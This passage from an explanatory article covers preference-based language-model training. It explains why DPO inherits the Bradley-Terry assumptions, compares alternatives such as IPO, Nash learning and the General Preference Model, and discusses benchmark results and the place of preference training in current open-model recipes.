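DPO removes the separate reward model and scores an answer as β times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it. The fourth step relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, so DPO still gives each answer one number, can't represent cyclic preferences, and treats all annotators as if they shared one standard.

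If people choose one answer over another 75% of the time, the two answers' scores must differ by log 3, or about 1.1. With β = 0.1, training must then multiply the ratio of the answers' probabilities by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. This requires only a small change per token, or piece of a word, because an answer contains many tokens. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens, raising the probability of each by less than 6% is enough.

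A more serious problem arises when annotators judge each pair only once, as they usually do. The preferred answer has then won every recorded comparison, like the undefeated chess player for whom Zermelo found no finite rating. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, so nothing in the formula stops training from pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, however large β is. In practice, developers stop training before that happens, and answers that share parameters limit each other's scores. DPO also doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall in quality without a reward model.

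### Three ways to relax Bradley-Terry

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the reward with the probability of winning. It maximises the chance that the model's answer beats one from a fixed opponent, minus the same KL penalty. The second step of the DPO derivation still applies, with an answer's win rate against the opponent in place of r. Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, training can change the ratio of two answers' probabilities by at most a factor of e^(1/β), even if every annotator chose the same answer. With β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000.

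IPO drops the Bradley-Terry curve but still ranks answers on a single scale. It scores each answer by its average win rate against a fixed set of opponents, which is close to a Borda count. In the earlier example with 55% and 45% of voters, if the opponent writes A, B and C equally often, B wins 65% of the time and A 53%, counting a match between identical answers as half a win. IPO would therefore favour B, as the Bradley-Terry fit does, although most voters prefer A.

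Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, removes the fixed opponent. It starts with a preference model that compares two answers and predicts which one people would choose. This model doesn't have to give each answer a score, so it can represent cycles. Two language models then compete to write answers that beat the other's. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of answering that no other would beat more than half the time.

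In the example with A, B and C, always writing A is an equilibrium because A beats each alternative 55% of the time. When the preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is a mixture. The earlier case had three types of judge who each care about one pair, with shares of 32%, 34% and 34%. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning would produce A and B 34% of the time each and C 32%. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, the mixture becomes 33% A, 33% B and 34% C, whereas training on a score would switch entirely from A to B.

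Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture represents a divided population better. Each user still receives only one answer, which may be the one they like least. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, add that Nash learning trains a model for the worst possible opponent, which may be too pessimistic for a chatbot. They also prove that it differs little from reward-based training when cycles are weak. In the procedure they analyse, the first round nearly reproduces training on each answer's average preference score, and the second adds most of the effect of the cycles. If people's choices between answers fit a single scale about as well as Arena's votes between models do, Nash learning should change little.

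A preference model that reads both answers takes a lot of computation when there are many answers to compare. The General Preference Model, a third approach, gives each answer several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, two numbers place each answer on a circle, and how strongly the model prefers one answer to another depends on the sine of the angle between them. Three answers spaced equally around the circle then form a cycle, in which each beats the next with a probability of about 70%. But no point on the circle beats all three, so this version can't represent an answer that is better than everything in a cycle.

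*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, by Huang and colleagues, solves this by adding an ordinary score. The gap between two answers becomes

(r₁ − r₂) + cyclic part

and an answer with a high enough r beats every member of the cycle. If the cyclic part is zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

### Results against Bradley-Terry

To compare the combined model with Bradley-Terry, Huang and colleagues first tested how often each reward model picked the best of four answers on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers subjects such as facts, mathematics and safety. They then used the reward models to train language models and had OpenAI models judge the results.

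| Test | Model sizes | Who decides | Bradley-Terry | With a cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, accuracy | 2B reward model | Benchmark's labels | 55.93% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2, accuracy | 8B reward model | Benchmark's labels | 70.10% | 70.95% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 2B reward model | GPT-4-Turbo | 40.9% | 46.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 2B reward model, 9B language model | GPT-4o-mini | 48.79% | 52.20% |

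The accuracy gains are small enough to be luck. The 8-billion-parameter model's 0.85-point lead is an average over six categories, some with few questions. Huang and colleagues emphasise its lead of 74.51% to 73.53% in the category where several answers are equally correct. Every score in that category is a multiple of 1/102, so it probably has 102 questions and the lead comes from a single one. In mathematics, the Bradley-Terry model was ahead by 4 points.

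The differences after training are larger, but they don't isolate the effect of cycles, because the version with a cyclic part also used a different training method. That method changes the weights of the two parts from round to round. By the third and last round, the ordinary score had a weight of 1.58 and the cyclic part 0.42, so the most successful version still relied mainly on a single score per answer. On AlpacaEval, training with Bradley-Terry raised the 9-billion-parameter model's win rate from 38.38% to 48.79%, three quarters of the improvement that the newer method achieved.

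The last two tests also measure success by a win rate, which is how often a language model acting as judge preferred the new model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. Munos and colleagues likewise evaluated Nash learning by having a language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare pairs of summaries. These researchers report their results as a single score, although they reject one for training. A win rate doesn't show whether the new model handles conflicting preferences better, and it can rise because the judge happens to like the model's style.

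The strongest argument for Bradley-Terry is that it works nearly as well as more flexible models and needs little compute. Scoring eight answers takes eight runs of a reward model, while a preference model that reads two answers at a time needs 28 runs to compare every pair. The General Preference Model needs only slightly more compute than Bradley-Terry, but its best accuracy at 8 billion parameters was 70.08%, no better than Bradley-Terry's. Bradley-Terry scores also gave about the right probabilities in Bai and colleagues' data on helpfulness, as long as the answers resembled those in the training data. Optimisation moves the language model away from that data, but this would harm a more flexible preference model too.

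### How much training still uses preferences

Developers now have other sources of reward. For a mathematics problem or code, a program can check the final answer or run tests, and give 1 for success and 0 for failure. For questions without a checkable answer, a written rubric can list what a good answer should contain, and an LLM judge can score each item. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites several methods that use rules or checklists. These methods score each answer on its own, as direct assessment did in the translation contest, and don't need the Bradley-Terry model.

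Leading companies don't publish how they divide training between these sources, so no reliable figure exists for the share that relies on pairwise preferences in 2026. Gauthier and colleagues still call RLHF the dominant way to make language models do what people want, but they don't measure its share. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI describes combining a main reward signal with others in 2025, but doesn't say how much of the main signal came from comparisons.

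Open models provide better evidence because their developers describe each stage of training. Wang and colleagues examined models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three series, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. All were trained first on example answers, then on preferences using DPO, and finally with checkable rewards. These recipes, the newest from 2025, still include preference training as a standard stage, but no longer as the last one. Larger commercial models may be trained differently.

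Preference training has a visible effect even when it is only one of several stages. In the three series, the share of answers with headings, lists or similar formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points during this stage, then stayed about the same during training on checkable rewards. A program that checks the result of a calculation gives no reward for removing an unnecessary list, so habits from the preference stage can survive in the finished model.
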